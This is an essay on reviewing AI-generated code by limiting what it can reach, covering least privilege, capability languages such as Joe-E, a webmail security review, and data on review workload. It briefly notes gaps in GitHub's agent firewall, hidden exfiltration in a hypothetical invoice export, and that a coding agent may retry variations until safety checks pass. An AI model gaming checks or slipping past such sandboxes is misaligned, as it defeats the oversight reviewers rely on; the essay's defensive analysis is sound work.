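# Reviewing AI-written code by limiting what it can reach

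## What has to be checked when an AI writes the code

Limiting what AI-written code can reach lets people review it without reading all of it. People decide which files, networks and other resources the code may use, and a mechanism outside the code enforces those limits. Reviewers then spend their time on the limits and on the parts of the code that have significant access. Much of the thinking comes from computer security research of the 1960s and 1970s. It now has a new use with coding agents, which are AI systems that write code and also run commands, read files and install packages (ready-made code by other people) as they work.

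A program is text, and it may run to many thousands of lines across many files. Programmers usually change it by editing a copy and then proposing that the edited lines be merged into the original. On GitHub, a widely used site for storing and discussing code, this proposal is called a pull request. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the usual process. Colleagues look at the diff, the list of changed lines, comment on it line by line, let automated tests run, and merge the change once it has the reviews and test results the project requires. Code review is the reading and commenting, and it is often the last time a person looks at the change.

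An agent's work can arrive in the same form. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* says that the agent can research a repository (the stored files of a project), plan a change, make it on a separate branch and create a pull request. Such tools are now common. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers reported using agents and a smaller follow-up from April 2026 in which 59% did. But people have not become faster at reading code to match. Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, argues that the bottleneck in high-stakes work is now checking code before it runs, rather than getting agents to write code that works. One practitioner quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) said, "The number of reviewers hasn't changed, and neither has the human attention available".

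### An invented example: the invoice export

In a hypothetical case, a small company asks a coding agent to add an invoice export to its accounting program. The export should read the invoices in one folder, fetch exchange rates from one online service, convert the amounts into the company's currency, and write the result to one spreadsheet. The agent submits a 3,000-line pull request.

*Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, reports that AI tools helped increase the volume of code at the software company Salesforce by about 30%, and that pull requests there regularly grew past 20 files and 1,000 lines.

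The export needs access to the folder, the exchange-rate service and the spreadsheet. It has no reason to use the payroll files, the bookkeeper's email or any other address on the internet. But on an ordinary computer, a program that the bookkeeper starts runs with nearly all of the bookkeeper's access, so any of the 3,000 lines could reach any of those. A reviewer who wants to rule that out by reading has to read every line, because one bad line is enough. AI Engineer, a site for software developers, describes a similar case, a generated program that turns a data file into a summary. The program normally takes only a few steps, but it can have many other effects. Installing a package can run other code first, inherited passwords can open remote services, and unlimited output can use up capacity that other programs share.

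### The code, and what the agent did while writing it

The pull request contains the new code but not everything the agent did to produce it. To build the invoice export, the agent might install a package for writing spreadsheets, run the accounting program's tests, and open a settings file to find where the invoices are. These actions take effect on a real machine whether or not anyone later accepts the code.

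Wu and colleagues therefore treat the code and the actions as two separate things to check. A command can delete data, or a file read can expose a secret, without leaving any mark in the diff. Suppose the settings file also holds the password to the company's bank connection. Many agents depend on an AI model that runs on another company's servers, and Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* that secrets in a project directory may be sent to that provider. A reviewer could read all 3,000 lines of the export, find nothing wrong, and not know that the password had been sent.

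The two checks also require different kinds of judgment. A reviewer can return to a diff later or show it to a colleague, but a request to run a command usually comes in the middle of a task, and the person answering has to predict what the command will do. Reviewing code carefully does not seem to make people careful about approving actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

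Adding a package can be both an action and a change to the program. Installing the spreadsheet package is an action, and it may run the package's setup code immediately. If the export depends on that package, the package's code also becomes part of the program that the bookkeeper uses every month.

### The working session and the shipped program

Limits can apply during two periods, the agent's working session and the life of the shipped program. The session begins when someone gives the agent a task and ends when the agent hands over its result. The program's life begins when the company starts using the merged code, and it may last for years.

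GitHub limits what its agent can reach during a session. The agent can open only the repository it is working on, and a person decides whether its changes become a pull request, according to *Agent execution limits and protections* from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. By default, according to GitHub, a firewall lets the agent contact only GitHub's own hosts and the addresses on an allowlist, which are mainly sites where programmers download packages and other tools. If the agent tries to contact any other address, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request that shows the reviewer the address and the command responsible.

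According to the same documentation, the firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, and only inside the working environment that GitHub provides. Even there, it does not cover some helper programs and setup steps, and GitHub warns that a sophisticated attack may get around it.

A firewall of this kind is one form of sandbox, an enforced boundary that keeps code from reaching files, networks or other resources it has not been granted. A sandbox around the session does not restrict the program when it later runs elsewhere. If one line of the invoice export sends a copy of every invoice to an unknown address, but only from next January onward, that line never runs during the session. The firewall therefore has nothing to block, and the pull request shows no warning. In January the program will be running on the bookkeeper's laptop, which GitHub's firewall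 does not cover.

The company also couldn't copy the session's limits onto the laptop, because the agent and the finished export need access to different things. The agent needs the source code, the tests and a place to download packages from, but it can test with made-up invoices. The export needs the real invoices and the exchange-rate service, and should never have to download a package. Limits that fit one would give the other access it doesn't need and block access it does.

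### Reach, permission and authority

The reach of a piece of code is everything it could read, change, contact or use up when it runs, directly or through other programs. "Use up" covers time, memory, disk space and money, and is included because code can do damage without reading any secrets. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, counts denial of use as a security violation, alongside the unauthorised release and modification of information.

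The phrase "through other programs" in the definition of reach needs explaining. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, distinguishes between permission and authority. Permission is what a program may do to the things it can access directly. Authority is all the effects it can bring about, either directly or through permitted dealings with other programs. In the paper's example, a program called Alice has permission to read a certain file and a program called Bob does not. But Alice also has permission to send Bob messages, and uses it to send copies of the text. Bob then has the authority to read the file without having permission, and neither program has broken a rule. Reach, as defined above, is authority in this sense, with the consumption of resources explicitly included.

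In the invoice example, the export has permission to write one spreadsheet. Suppose the company also runs a program that emails everything in the spreadsheet's folder to its clients each night. Then the export has the authority to send the clients anything it can write in the spreadsheet. Its list of permissions is the same whether or not the mailing program exists.

A reviewer can look up permissions in the system's current settings, but working out authority also takes some knowledge of how other programs behave. Miller and Shapiro note that nobody can predict in general whether a program will eventually gain access to something. Analysis can only give a cautious bound, which is either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". In the crudest version, the reviewer looks only at how permissions are arranged and assumes that every program along the way will pass on whatever it can. For the export and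 the clients' inboxes, the result is "maybe". A reviewer who reads the mailing program and finds that it sends only PDF files, never spreadsheets, can change the result to "no" for this route, but then has to trust that the program will stay as it is.

Lists of permissions can also understate who can use an object. Miller and Shapiro discuss an earlier proposal to give a security officer, after a break-in, a list of everyone with permission to use the compromised object. Suppose Alice followed good practice and gave Bob access only through a go-between that she can switch off later. The list will then omit Bob, although he could use the object all along.

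### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder also stated the principle of least privilege, on which most later work in this area rests. It says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or an error and reduces the number of ways in which powerful programs can interfere with one another. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects that a privilege has been misused. They mentioned this last reason almost in passing in 1975, but it may be the most important one for a team with more code than it can read.

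They paired it with a default of refusing access unless something explicitly allows it, because this makes mistakes easier to notice. If a list of permitted items leaves out the exchange-rate service, the export fails on the first day and somebody fixes the list. A hostile address missing from a list of forbidden items may go unnoticed for years, because everything appears to work.

Ordinary computers fall far short of least privilege. Miller and Shapiro give the example of the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, respond to the player and perhaps save a game. On the systems they describe, it runs with all of the player's authority, so it could search the player's email for something to sell without breaking any of the system's rules.

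They trace part of the problem to how people hand things to programs, using two Unix commands that copy files as an example. The command "cp" receives the names of two files and has to open them itself. Because those names could refer to any of the user's files, it must be able to open any file the user could. "cat" can be used so that the user's command shell opens both files first and passes them to it already open. Those two open files are all the authority the copying requires. (On existing systems, "cat" still gets the user's full authority, but it doesn't need it.) An open file passed this way is close to what security researchers call a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and gives the power to use it. The invoice export could likewise receive one open folder and one open spreadsheet instead of access to the whole disk.

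"Least privilege" can mean least permission or least authority, and Miller and Shapiro consider the difference enormous. An export whose only permission was to send requests to an all-powerful helper program would look tightly restricted on paper, even though it could act through the helper. Least authority is the more useful meaning for a reviewer, but it is also harder to check.

### Bound the reach, review the bound, read the code that holds power

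The proposal for AI-written code has three steps. First, the team limits what the code can reach, using a mechanism the code cannot switch off. Second, a person reviews those limits, asking, for example, whether an invoice export should have access to this folder, this service and this spreadsheet. Third, people closely read only the code that uses this access directly. In the export, that might be the small part that opens the folder, contacts the service and saves the file, while most of the 3,000 lines arrange columns and add up totals. The size of that part depends on how the agent built the program.

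The code that enforces the bound also needs a close reading. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that ordinary use won't reveal its faults, because people doing their work seldom try to open things they shouldn't. They conclude that protection mechanisms need line-by-line inspection and must be small enough to make that practical.

Recent work on agents applies the same idea. Winninger argues that methods long used to manage large teams of human engineers, such as access control and network policies, apply directly to coding agents. Odersky and colleagues aim to verify, without reviewing the agent's code, that it performs the intended steps and no others.

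These limits do not show that the code is correct. Miller and Shapiro give the example of a pocket calculator from a manufacturer the buyer does not trust. The buyer can see that no wires come out of the box, and so can type in private finances without fear that the calculator will send them to its maker, but this does not show that the sums are right. Similarly, the invoice export could stay within its folder, its service and its spreadsheet and still apply last month's exchange rates or leave out every refund, and the company would file an incorrect tax return based on it.

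A bound can also permit actions that are harmless alone but harmful in combination. Odersky and colleagues make this objection to simple permission rules, which can let an agent read a secret in one step and send it out in a later one. The export has to read invoices and contact the exchange-rate service. If the bound permits both without further restriction, the code could put a client's name and the amount owed into its request for today's rate.

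## Measuring the review burden

Review burden is the human time and attention needed to become justifiably confident that a change is acceptable. A team can estimate the time by dividing the lines of code its agents produce each week by the number of lines a person can properly read in an hour. If its reviewers comfortably have that many hours, the team has less need for limits on what the code can reach, which take effort to write and maintain.

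Suppose the company with the invoice export has two people who can each review code for eight hours a week, and its agent submits three pull requests a week of 3,000 lines each. At 400 lines an hour, reviewing those 9,000 lines takes 22.5 hours, but the company has only 16. Unless the reviewers start to skim, the backlog grows by 6.5 hours a week and reaches 65 hours after ten weeks, which is about a month of their review time.

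Eight hours a week is a realistic allowance for code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, and the median answer was 6 to 10 hours of reviewing a week. It sampled people who had recently commented on code, so the figure for all developers may be lower. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), 84% of the research software engineers spent no more than five hours a week.

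A team should count changes as well as lines, because counting lines alone understates the time it takes to review small changes. *DeputyDev* (2025), a paper about an AI review tool, notes that every review takes some fixed time, whatever its size, mainly because the reviewer has to switch tasks. If that fixed time is ten minutes, three large pull requests add half an hour to the company's week, while the same 9,000 lines split into 90 small ones would add 15 hours.

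### Where the reading rate comes from

The often-quoted review limit of a few hundred lines an hour goes back to a study at Cisco that finished in May 2006. For ten months, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product before it was checked in. Their review tool recorded the lines, person-hours and defects found in 2,500 reviews, covering 3.2 million lines in total. Smart Bear Software, which made the tool, analysed the data, and AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* gives the company's own summary.

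Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when a review covered more than 200 lines or when they read faster. The summary recommends reading no more than 400 lines at once, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour, which implies stopping after about an hour. It concludes that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Reviewers weren't assigned a reading speed, so some may have read faster because the code was simple and had few defects. Nobody knew how many defects the code really contained. The totals also average 1,280 lines per review, over three times the recommended maximum, so either the developers often exceeded it or a few very large reviews dominate the data. Conley, in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, thought the write-up read "a bit like a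 sales pitch".

Better evidence supports a lower rate. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) whose developers had reviewed their own work, and controlled for differences in ability. Reviewing at 200 lines an hour or less was effective, in the sense that it found a little more than half of the defects. At 200 lines an hour, reviewing the invoice export would take 15 hours instead of 7.5 and still miss many of its bugs.

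Both studies concern code that people wrote, and neither measures how fast anyone can read an agent's work. Large changes also make any single rate doubtful. The reviewers observed in *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) read straight through changes of up to six files and 176 lines, but they split larger changes into chunks or chose a reading order based on difficulty. Reviewers also tend to give earlier files more attention, according to research reviewed in *Does Order Matter?* (2026).

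Reading code for security can be much slower. *Bugdar* (2025) reports an audit in which two engineers spent ten days on 10,000 lines of smart-contract code (programs that run on a blockchain and often control money) and still missed some vulnerabilities. With eight-hour days, that is about 60 lines an hour per engineer. At that rate, the invoice export would take one engineer six days. The audit was chosen because it was slow, as a comparison for the AI review tool that *Bugdar* also describes.

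Calculating the burden at 400 lines an hour therefore gives a figure close to the minimum. A team that cannot keep up at that rate is almost certainly not reading its code properly, and even a team that can may miss many bugs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of the Mozilla project in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that the reviewers approved.

### A real case: porting Bun

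Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner describes using Claude that May to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once, and Sumner merged the result after 11 days.

A reviewer would have had to read the 1,009,272 lines that the merged change added, including comments. At 400 lines an hour, that takes about 2,520 hours, or 63 forty-hour weeks. A developer who reviews for eight hours a week would need six years. At the same rate, reading the Zig version, which had 535,496 lines not counting comments, takes about 1,340 hours, or 33 forty-hour weeks.

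Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the port by hand. Reading every line would have taken roughly two-fifths of the labour that the AI saved. The delay was a bigger obstacle, because the 11-day port would have taken more than a year with one reader, or several months with a small group.

Sumner relied mainly on tests. Bun's test suite was written in a third language, TypeScript, so it could run unchanged against the new version. It made more than a million checks on some systems, and Sumner merged only after the whole suite passed on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted. At least two separate copies of Claude also reviewed each piece of work. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching discrepancies and read "a lot of the code" himself, with the Zig and Rust versions side by side.

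By July the team had fixed all 19 known regressions, things that had worked before the port and then broke. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that updated the development server sat inside a check that Rust removes from finished builds. The line ran in testing but was missing from the version users would get, which a tired human reader could easily have missed too.

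The port seems to have gone well. Willison (2026), a programmer who inspected his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code that July, found signs that it was already running on the Rust version. But a port is unusually easy to check without reading the code, because the old program shows what the new one should do. The invoice export has no predecessor and no large collection of tests. Tests also seldom show that a program does nothing beyond what it should, since they mostly check that it does what is expected. A version of Bun that also copied users' files to a stranger could in principle have passed all of Bun's tests.

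### What happens when code outruns reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the best record of a company in this position. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

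The median reviewer left written comments on about three pull requests a month both before and after, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and AI reviewers covered much of the difference. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, after allowing for their size.

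Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined GitHub repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. From early 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, the median amount of code from regular contributors rose by 183%. Human comments per changed line fell to 36% of their earlier rate where there were signs of AI use, and to 46% elsewhere. With nearly three times the code and well under half the comments per line, the total number of comments would have stayed about the same. This estimate is rough because the figures don't cover exactly the same code, but it is consistent with reviewers spreading a fixed amount of attention over more lines.

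*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, which also looked at public pull requests, suggests the opposite. It found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026. But for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code gets independent review more often than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less often otherwise.

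It is less clear that code has got worse. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that undo earlier changes, and no sign of extra bug fixes soon after AI-authored code was merged. They warn that these measures miss many defects and failures. Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work, reports much worse results from 22,000 developers. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, cites its finding that when teams moved from low to high AI use, median review time rose by 441.5% and incidents per pull request by 242.7%. Osmani notes that Faros has a commercial interest. Other changes made while a team's AI use was rising could also have affected these figures. Together, the two sources give fairly good evidence that review has slowed, but the effect on defects remains unsettled.

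Controlled experiments have not settled how much work review takes. In the best-known trial, from 2025, the evaluation group METR randomised whether 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI. AI slowed them down, as *Vibe Coding* (2026) recounts, but the trial timed whole tasks rather than reviews, and the tools have changed a great deal since.

A November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…* (Kerner, 2026) reports that CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. The company benefits if review is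 seen as a bottleneck, so the 45% deserves some caution.

The answers about how people review are harder to dismiss as marketing. About 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, though 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail. Just 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change would affect the system's design and how far damage could spread if it went wrong. Limiting what the code can reach, and showing reviewers what it can reach, is meant to supply part of that context.

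### Is reviewing time really what is scarce?

The calculation treats reviewers' hours as the scarce resource, but many practitioners would say the problem lies elsewhere. *3100 Opinions* collects their explanations from engineering blogs and Reddit threads. Some writers do blame the speed of agents. Others say that people disengage because they enjoy reviewing less than coding, or that strangers flood open-source projects with poor contributions that maintainers have to sort out. Some think human review is no longer necessary. *3100 Opinions* combines these accounts into a causal model with 67 links between factors. Its main claim is that whether AI makes review better or worse depends on the team's expertise and how it organises the work. The paper presents the model as a theory to test, since its sources are arguments rather than observed practice and include many early adopters and vendors.

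One rival diagnosis is that understanding is scarce and the hours in the calculation are a symptom. threedots.tech's *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* describes a seemingly simple feature that came to 50,000 lines. It argues that reviewing so much AI-generated code is much harder than reviewing the same amount from a person, and that agents should write more readable code. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) gives a related explanation, based on work with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43 more. A reviewer usually knows which parts of a colleague's work to doubt, but a model writes shaky code in the same confident style as sound code, so the reviewer can't tell where to slow down. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, proposes a better tool as the solution.

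Osmani places the difficulty earlier, in missing intent. An agent's reasoning usually disappears once it has produced the code, so the reviewer has to work out what the change was for. He describes a solo developer who ships around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing them, putting the effort into detailed plans beforehand instead. Newman and colleagues found some support for this at much larger scale. Of the developers they asked, 56% said they spend more effort than before on verifying that changes address the right problem, and 15% disagreed. In a survey reported in *On to the Next Bottleneck* (2026), by the investment firm Madrona, 57% of respondents named the wait for code review as a new bottleneck and 49% named unclear specifications. The two answers clearly overlap, and respondents may well be describing the same delay.

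Or there may simply be too much code. In *More code review is bad*, Brown argues that reviewing code is more tiring than writing it, so a team can't turn its writing hours into reviewing hours, and that managers should stop pushing for more output. CodeRabbit's chief executive, quoted by Kerner, says product managers had to choose what to build when engineering time was expensive, but now "that gate is gone". Evidence from He and colleagues counts against the crudest version of this argument, because the added pull requests at their company were larger than before and leaned towards features and bug fixes rather than routine upkeep. They acknowledge, though, that they did not measure what the added code was worth.

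*The End of Code Review* (2026) questions whether the shortage matters, citing research at Microsoft in which reviews rarely found deep errors in logic. If so, reading less code does less harm than it would if reviews caught more bugs. But the research does not show that teams can stop checking for code that steals or destroys something.

Limiting what the code can reach would help most where reviewers lack time or understanding, because they could leave some of the code unread or only partly understood. It would do little about missing intent or unneeded code.

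Fairly simple experiments could distinguish between the diagnoses. A company could plant defects in some changes and give randomly chosen reviewers twice as long as other reviewers to check the same changes. If the reviewers with extra time found many more defects, the problem would be a shortage of time. If they found hardly any more and still couldn't explain what the code did, the problem would be understanding the code, and a more readable version of the same program should help. To test whether missing intent is the problem, the company could attach a clear statement of purpose to half of the pull requests and see whether reviewers worked faster and caught more changes that solved the wrong problem.

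Unneeded code would take longer to detect, because someone would have to follow merged features for months and count those that people used and those that the team later deleted. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for studies that follow AI-authored changes after merging, and for controlled studies of reviewers' fatigue and how readily they trust automation. Until such results exist, a team can run a small study of its own by recording whether each slow review was delayed because the reviewer lacked time, needed the code explained, or needed to know what the change was for.

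## Deciding which code still has to be read

The company in the example has more code than its reviewers have time to read, so some of it will go unread. The reviewers can choose what to skip based on what the code is able to do, instead of skipping whatever they are too tired to read. To do this, a reviewer states a property that must hold, lists every component that could break it, and reads only those. The other components may be full of bugs, but those bugs can't break this property.

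*Language and Framework Support for Reviewably-Secure Software Systems*, a Berkeley dissertation, calls a system "reviewably secure" if an experienced programmer with the source code can easily verify that it is secure. Many reviews have the more modest aim that *Fine-Grained Privilege Separation for Web Applications* (Krishnamurthy, Mettler and Wagner, 2010) describes, a best-effort search for bugs that starts in the most likely places. If such a search finds nothing, the reviewer still can't say that the system is secure.

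### Two bounds on access

Mettler, Wagner and Close explain in *Joe-E* that a reviewer needs two upper bounds. One covers all the capabilities a given block of code could ever obtain, and the other covers all the code that could ever obtain a given capability.

The bound on a block of code helps when someone wants to run a component without reading it. Mettler and colleagues give the example of a downloaded plug-in that decodes image files. If it receives only the bytes of an image and returns only a bitmap, the worst it can do is return the wrong image. The bound on a capability identifies which components to read. If only four components could ever obtain the power to change a file, reviewers need to read those four.

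To find either bound, a reviewer can draw a graph of the program's objects, with an arrow from each object to every object it refers to. A piece of code can reach, at most, the objects its variables refer to and any objects the arrows lead to from there. As with the export and the clients' inboxes, this bound may overstate what the code can reach, and the reviewer can tighten it by reading the code of the objects on those paths.

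In most languages neither bound is much use, because code can obtain almost anything without being passed a reference to it. An object-capability language prevents this, so code can affect only the objects, including files and network connections, that it holds references to. Joe-E is an object-capability language made by removing features from Java. Every Joe-E program is also a Java program and runs on ordinary Java software, but a tool called the verifier rejects any source file that uses a removed feature.

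### What Joe-E removes, and why

Mettler and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an append-only log, written as a class (a template for objects) of about ten lines. The class keeps its text in a private field, and its one public method adds text at the end. To confirm that nobody can alter or delete an earlier entry, a reviewer only has to read the class if it is written in Joe-E, but has to read the rest of the program as well if it is written in Java.

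One reason is reflection, which lets a running Java program inspect and change its own parts, even those marked "private". Code anywhere in the program could therefore get the log's text and rewrite it. Native methods, which are written in languages such as C, can do the same because they don't have to follow Java's rules. Joe-E code can't use reflection or native methods.

If a programmer stores the log in a global variable, any code in the program can obtain it and add entries. Joe-E allows global data only if neither the data nor anything it refers to can ever change.

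Java's standard library is the largest hole. It lets any code open any file by name, so a component that has never used the log object could still open the log's file and edit it. Joe-E permits only a selected part of the library, and Mettler and colleagues call this selection "taming". It excludes the method that turns a file's name into access to the file. It also excludes a method that finds a file's parent folder, because code could call it repeatedly to get from one permitted file to the whole disk.

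One of Joe-E's less obvious restrictions is that error reports can contain only unchangeable data. A Java error report can carry objects, so a component that fails could otherwise accidentally pass a private capability to whichever code catches the error.

The trusted base is the code that must be correct for a given property to hold, and it differs from one property to the next. For "nobody can alter old entries", the only application code in it is the log class. For "every incoming network request gets an entry", it also includes the component that receives the requests. The verifier and the underlying Java software are in the trusted base for both properties.

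### The webmail review

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried the method on a small but complete webmail service, which they built with Capsules, their web framework written mainly in Joe-E. They set out to establish two properties for any user, Alice. The integrity property is that an attacker without her password cannot use the service to affect her mailbox, except by sending her an email. The privacy property is that such an attacker cannot use the service to learn anything new about the content of her messages, leaving aside covert signals.

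The reviewers considered that the attacker might be colluding with the programmers who wrote the service's components. Because the review didn't depend on the programmers' good intentions, it is a good model for reviewing code written by an agent. The reviewers did trust the system administrator and the underlying web server and mail software.

The service has eight servlets, components that each handle one kind of request. The framework keeps a separate store of objects, called a session, for each visit. A policy file lists which session objects each servlet may read or replace, and the framework gives the servlet only those. Servlets cannot keep data of their own between requests. The table shows which components have power over Alice's existing mail, judging only by their access.

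| Component | Could change her mail | Could read her mail |
|---|---|---|
| Session initializer | Yes | Yes |
| Authentication object | Yes | Yes |
| Account-creation object | Yes | Yes |
| Login servlet | Briefly, at login | Briefly, at login |
| Delete servlet | Yes, in her session | No |
| Inbox and Read servlets | No | Yes |
| Servlets for writing mail and logging out | No | No |

To check integrity, Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with the session initializer, the only part of the application that can get access to files without being given it. The initializer is written in ordinary Java, so they had to check that it used no unsafe features. They found that it used its file access only to build the authentication object, which receives the directory of all mailboxes.

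The authentication object has one method, which takes a name and a password and returns that user's mailbox. The reviewers confirmed that it requires the correct password and then disables itself. Each session starts with only one such object, so the session can never obtain a second person's mailbox. The account-creation object can also reach the directory, but the reviewers found that it only creates accounts that don't already exist. It also restricts the characters in user names, because the mail software might otherwise treat two different names as the same mailbox.

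An attacker might still influence code that runs for Alice, so the reviewers looked for objects that connect one user's session to another's. They found and read three, which handle authentication, account creation and sending mail. They also checked that the delete servlet doesn't look at a message's content or at other accounts when it decides what to delete, so nobody can make it delete one of Alice's messages by emailing her another. The login servlet briefly receives her mailbox, and they confirmed that it doesn't change anything in it.

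To check privacy, they reused what they had learned about the initializer and the two objects. Once Alice has logged in, only one object in her session can read her mail, and the policy file gives that object to two servlets, Inbox and Read. Inbox lists her messages with their subject lines, and Read displays one message. Both send the text only to Alice's browser and don't leave it in the session for other servlets. If either had left it there, they would also have had to read every servlet that could retrieve it.

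Reviewers could leave the servlet for writing mail unread, even if a hostile programmer had written it. It can send any text to anyone, which would normally make it a priority for review, but it never holds Alice's messages and has no way to get them. When checking for privacy, reviewers could also skip the delete servlet, because it can remove messages but not open them.

Checking both properties saved less reading than checking either alone. Integrity required reading the login and delete servlets, and privacy added Inbox and Read, so only four of the eight servlets could stay unread. Each further property would probably have lengthened the list of servlets to read. Krishnamurthy and colleagues don't say how many lines they read. Their privacy argument also omits the login servlet, which briefly holds the mailbox. This mattered little because they had already read that servlet for integrity,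 but it shows that people who compile such lists by hand can miss an entry.

### What the argument depends on

The method protects only the property that somebody stated. Inbox puts message file names, which contain timing information, into web addresses, and other sites can sometimes read those addresses. Krishnamurthy and colleagues accepted this because their property covers the content of messages, not their timing. If Alice were a journalist who needed to hide when a source had written to her, the same code would not protect her.

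The enforcement must also be sound, because a single hole means reviewers have to read all the code they had skipped. Mettler and colleagues report that a security review of E, an earlier object-capability language, found several unsafe methods that its designers had allowed by mistake. They admit that they could have made the same mistake. Capsules had a known gap that let one servlet call another with a made-up session, which might fool code that treats an object's type as proof of where it came from.

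Mathematical proof can close such gaps, at least for small mechanisms. In *Griotte*, Rousseau, Georges and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified version of CHERIoT, a processor design and small operating system that divide software into compartments. In one example, a compartment whose code the reviewer knows lends one number to an unread compartment B and later another to an unread compartment C. Their computer-checked proof shows that C cannot change the number lent to B, even if both are hostile, as long as neither can call the other. The reviewer can check that condition in fixed lists of which compartment may call which. Compartments call each other through the switcher, about 150 lines of code that the researchers also proved correct.

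Most trusted bases are far larger than 150 lines. The webmail review trusted the Java software, the web server and the mail program, which together are much larger than the application. This is fairly reasonable because thousands of other applications depend on the same software, so one careful review can serve them all. The company has to review the application's own trusted code itself. Waterken, a server that Mettler and colleagues describe, has about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 of ordinary Java. Those 4,000 lines, nearly a quarter of the total, need to be reviewed as carefully as any Java program.

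### Evidence from larger systems

Krishnamurthy and colleagues believed their framework would make large programs easier to review, but said it was unknown whether review would become easy enough to make verification practical. Later evidence comes mostly from a related technique, which confines dangerous operations to a few modules that experts review.

*Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) describes how Google does this. One dangerous operation is sending a database a command built from text, because an attacker who controls part of the text may control the command (SQL injection). Google's tools reject any code that uses such an operation directly, unless experts have reviewed the module and added it to an allowlist. Other code calls the reviewed modules. Kern reports no SQL injection vulnerabilities in over a decade across hundreds of applications. Reports of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's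 text runs as code in another person's browser, averaged less than one a year across hundreds of applications combined.

These are Google's figures about its own products, but they are hard to dismiss because both kinds of bug are common elsewhere. They show that a small group of experts can read the powerful code for thousands of developers.

Kern says the technique assumes well-meaning developers. A determined programmer could rebuild an attacker's text one character at a time from approved pieces, and the tools would accept the result. He considers trusted developers very unlikely to write anything so obviously wrong. That assumption is less safe for a coding agent, which may keep trying variations until the checks pass.

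*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google's Android system contains about 5 million lines of Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most memory errors. About 4% of that code is in blocks marked "unsafe", which permit operations that the compiler can't check. At 400 lines an hour, reading all the Rust would take 12,500 hours, and reading only the unsafe blocks would take 500. The actual time would be somewhere in between. Kern warns that a reviewer must read the whole module around an unsafe block, because the block's safety may depend on code elsewhere in the module.

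Android's developers had found one potential memory vulnerability in their Rust code. It was in unsafe code, and they fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million lines in Android's older C and C++ code. People have had less time to find bugs in the newer code, which makes Rust look somewhat better than it is, but this could hardly explain such a large gap. Rust changes also took about 25% less time to review than C++ changes. The compiler catches many mistakes before a reviewer sees them, so separating unsafe code may have contributed little to the shorter reviews.

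Both cases concern general kinds of bug that experts can define once for every program. The webmail properties were specific to one application, and somebody had to work out which of its components mattered. Google's results therefore make it more credible that the method works at scale, but they don't answer the question that Krishnamurthy and colleagues left open.

### What it costs

Taming libraries takes the most work. Somebody has to examine each method for hidden access, and Mettler and colleagues call the difficulty of this work "a substantial weakness in our approach". They had tamed only a small part of Java's library. Every later Joe-E program can reuse a tamed method, so the work decreases over time, but the first teams do most of it. Existing programs also rarely fit Joe-E's restrictions, because their programmers assumed that any code could open whatever it needed.

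Applications also ran more slowly on Capsules. In a test that listed the subjects of 1,000 messages, an application handled about 20% fewer requests on Capsules than on the standard framework. Capsules did not support databases, because its designers had found no good way to give a component access to only part of one. That alone would have prevented many business programs from using it.

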